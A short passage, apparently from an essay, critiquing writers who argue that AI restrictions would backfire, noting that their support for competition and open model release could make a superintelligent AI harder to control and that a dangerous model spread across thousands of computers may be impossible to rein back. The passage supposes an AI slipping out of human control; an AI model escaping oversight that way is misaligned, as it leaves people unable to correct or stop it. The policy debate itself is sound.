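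But their claim that restrictions would backfire is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation. A commenter on their newsletter essay asked how they could be confident of it if uncertainty applies in both directions, and whether policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Some of their proposals fail that test, since they favor promoting competition and releasing models openly, and they concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course, but changing course may not be possible once a dangerous model is on thousands of computers. To make a decision like that, a government has to judge how likely the worst outcome is.
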